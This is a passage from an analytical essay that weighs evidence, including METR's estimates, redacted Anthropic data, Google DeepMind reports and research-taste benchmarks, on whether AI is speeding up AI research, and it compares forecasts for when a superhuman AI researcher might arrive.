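The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR offers for this lower figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not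 be surprising.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI's contribution would be 1.3 times.

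By Cotra's rule, a factor of 1.7 requires researchers to be about six times as productive, and a factor of 1.3 requires less than three times. She thinks the productivity increase behind METR's result may be as high as tenfold, because after months of faster progress the company has used up many of the easier ideas. A tenfold increase would be like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, which is more than nine assistants each would provide.

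Anthropic's staff do report gains of this size. According to Cotra, they informally estimate a gain of about twelvefold with the company's internal models, up from fourfold in April. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstate theirs by as much, the actual gain would be about eightfold, which is still enough for a factor of 1.7.

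But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, and the earlier claim of a fourfold gain had met with strong doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the gain were that large, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI and have technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely. Measures of output don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

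METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. The acceleration so far therefore comes from people working with AI, and nobody has shown that AI can speed up its own development without them.

### The redacted evidence and the choice of baseline

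The public can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

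This matters most for two of the conclusions. One is the 80% guess, for which the public has almost no supporting data. The other is that METR, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Unfortunately, outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding, and bottlenecks are exactly what the two sides disagree about.

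In August, Anthropic publicly described a smaller speed-up from AI than the outside estimate, although one might suspect the company of wanting to look fast, particularly as it prepares to sell shares to the public. It called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. In a private version of the statement, it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

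Anthropic had a reason to be careful about the number 2, because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company crosses the threshold when progress reaches that speed and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold, though it agrees with the company that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

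I think the choice of baseline is a more serious problem than the company's motives. METR compares the past year with a period that began in March 2024, but Anthropic had no reasoning model until February 2025. If Anthropic's models followed the pattern in Epoch AI's own index, improving by 6 points a year before that date and 14 afterwards, they would have averaged about 9.4 points a year over the baseline period. Growth 1.9 times as fast would be about 18 points a year, only 1.3 times the rate for reasoning models. This calculation is rough because it uses one index to interpret another, but METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower.

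Publicly available models also show less of a change, as Epoch AI's index has grown steadily since September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A jump and a faster trend can look much the same after a year, and outsiders can't test the models behind the newest data points, which are the most useful for telling the two apart.

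### Google DeepMind's findings

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion a month earlier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. Google's internal index of capability had risen steadily, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The model itself scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

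In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors.

Both statements could be true, even though they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research work each year to maintain its pace. AI could supply that extra work and so be a major factor in Google's progress without speeding it up. The situation may also have changed in six weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. He gave no figure that would distinguish between these explanations, so I would give more weight to the October report, which at least compared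 progress with an earlier trend.

Google and Anthropic could also have sped up by different amounts. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together fits a large speedup at some companies and almost none at others, but it also fits a modest speedup everywhere that Anthropic's index exaggerated.

### Choosing which experiments to run

If chips for experiments are the main limit, AI that writes code faster won't help much, since a company will still have to wait for its experiments to finish. AI that chooses better experiments, a skill researchers call research taste, would help a great deal, because the company would learn more from the same chips.

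In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested research judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had the same coding agent run everyone's experiments. The person or model being tested only designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

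Under Cotra's rule, getting 2.3 times as much out of each chip is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, so methods would improve about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3), on top of any gain from faster work. If the result carries over to a real company, it weakens the argument that a shortage of chips will stop the feedback. It may not carry over, because eight tasks is a small sample and outside experts don't know a laboratory's models as well as its own researchers do. Such familiarity made a large difference when METR timed repairs to its own software.

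Models did much worse on a test with a similar name. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It compared their answers with those of experienced researchers, who had first discussed their disagreements, and kept only the judgments in which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree on 77%.

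Newer models did no better. In a rerun by Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by five points in either direction, so the results don't show that judgement got worse, but they also show no sign of a skill that doubles every three months.

In *TasteVal*, a model can change course after seeing the results of its experiments, and it is scored on the actual results. In *TASTE*, it has to predict which whole project experts would value, without running anything. Companies can train models on the first kind of judgement because experiments produce a score. Laboratories use the second kind to choose what to work on for the next year, and AI seems much further from replacing people there.

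### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's result surprised even forecasters known for expecting fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's result. The most aggressive of these, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026.

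The group then moved its forecast dates earlier. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

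They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

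The methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's chart of its own automation and what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so a mistake about Anthropic would shift most of the dates together. The first method also has a weakness of its own, because it keeps only the runs of the group's model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up. The model had given that result a very low probability, so the method relies on the model exactly where it had just failed. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also warn that they wrote the update quickly and that it may contain errors.

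How much a forecaster should change their estimate depends on how reliable METR's judgement is. Someone who began with a 4% chance of a speed-up this large would need evidence 24 times more likely if the speed-up is real than if it isn't to reach even odds. The published figures alone, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9, don't seem that strong to me. METR's staff saw much more than they could publish, so a reader who trusts them can reasonably raise their estimate further.

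Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who co-wrote the study of how much better training data has helped, changed position for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. That progress is valuable as separate evidence because anyone can check the proofs. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI agents can work on thousands of proofs at once, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on many chips.

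Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, who helped to correct the Chinchilla scaling law, gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

The closer comparison between the two sides is Erdil's 20% before 2029 and the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% before 2028, which concern nearly the same level of ability. These probabilities differ by a factor of two or three, and even Erdil, the more cautious forecaster, takes seriously the possibility of an explosion within about two years. The 13-year gap between the 2040 and 2027 forecasts overstates the disagreement, because full automation is a much bigger step than automating research at one AI company.

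### Measurements that would separate the two views

If the feedback is compounding, Anthropic's pace should keep rising in 2027, to well above twice the old rate. If 2026 brought a one-time jump, or if easy ideas are running out, the pace should level off or fall. Within a few months, the same index can show which is happening, unless its benchmarks saturate first. Bot Mutiny notes that saturation is already becoming a problem.

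Public models' scores offer a slower test, but nobody can redact them. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best model's score should rise from 166 in September 2026 to around 181 a year later. If the whole industry doubled its pace, the score should reach around 196. A score near 181 would mean that the acceleration was either temporary or confined to one or two companies.

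Neither test shows why the pace changed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data consists mainly of benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose that companies directly track the extent of automation and its effects, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. An even better approach would be an experiment in which a company randomly assigned research projects to teams with different amounts of AI help and different numbers of chips, then compared which made more difference. This would measure the quantity on which the feedback argument depends. But it would be expensive, and researchers who like AI tools might refuse to take part, as some developers did in METR's later study.

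Waiting for the forecast dates to pass would be less decisive than it sounds. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a 50% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, and Erdil gives at most 20%. If it happens, the odds shift towards the AI Futures Project by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't happen by then, they shift towards Erdil by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.
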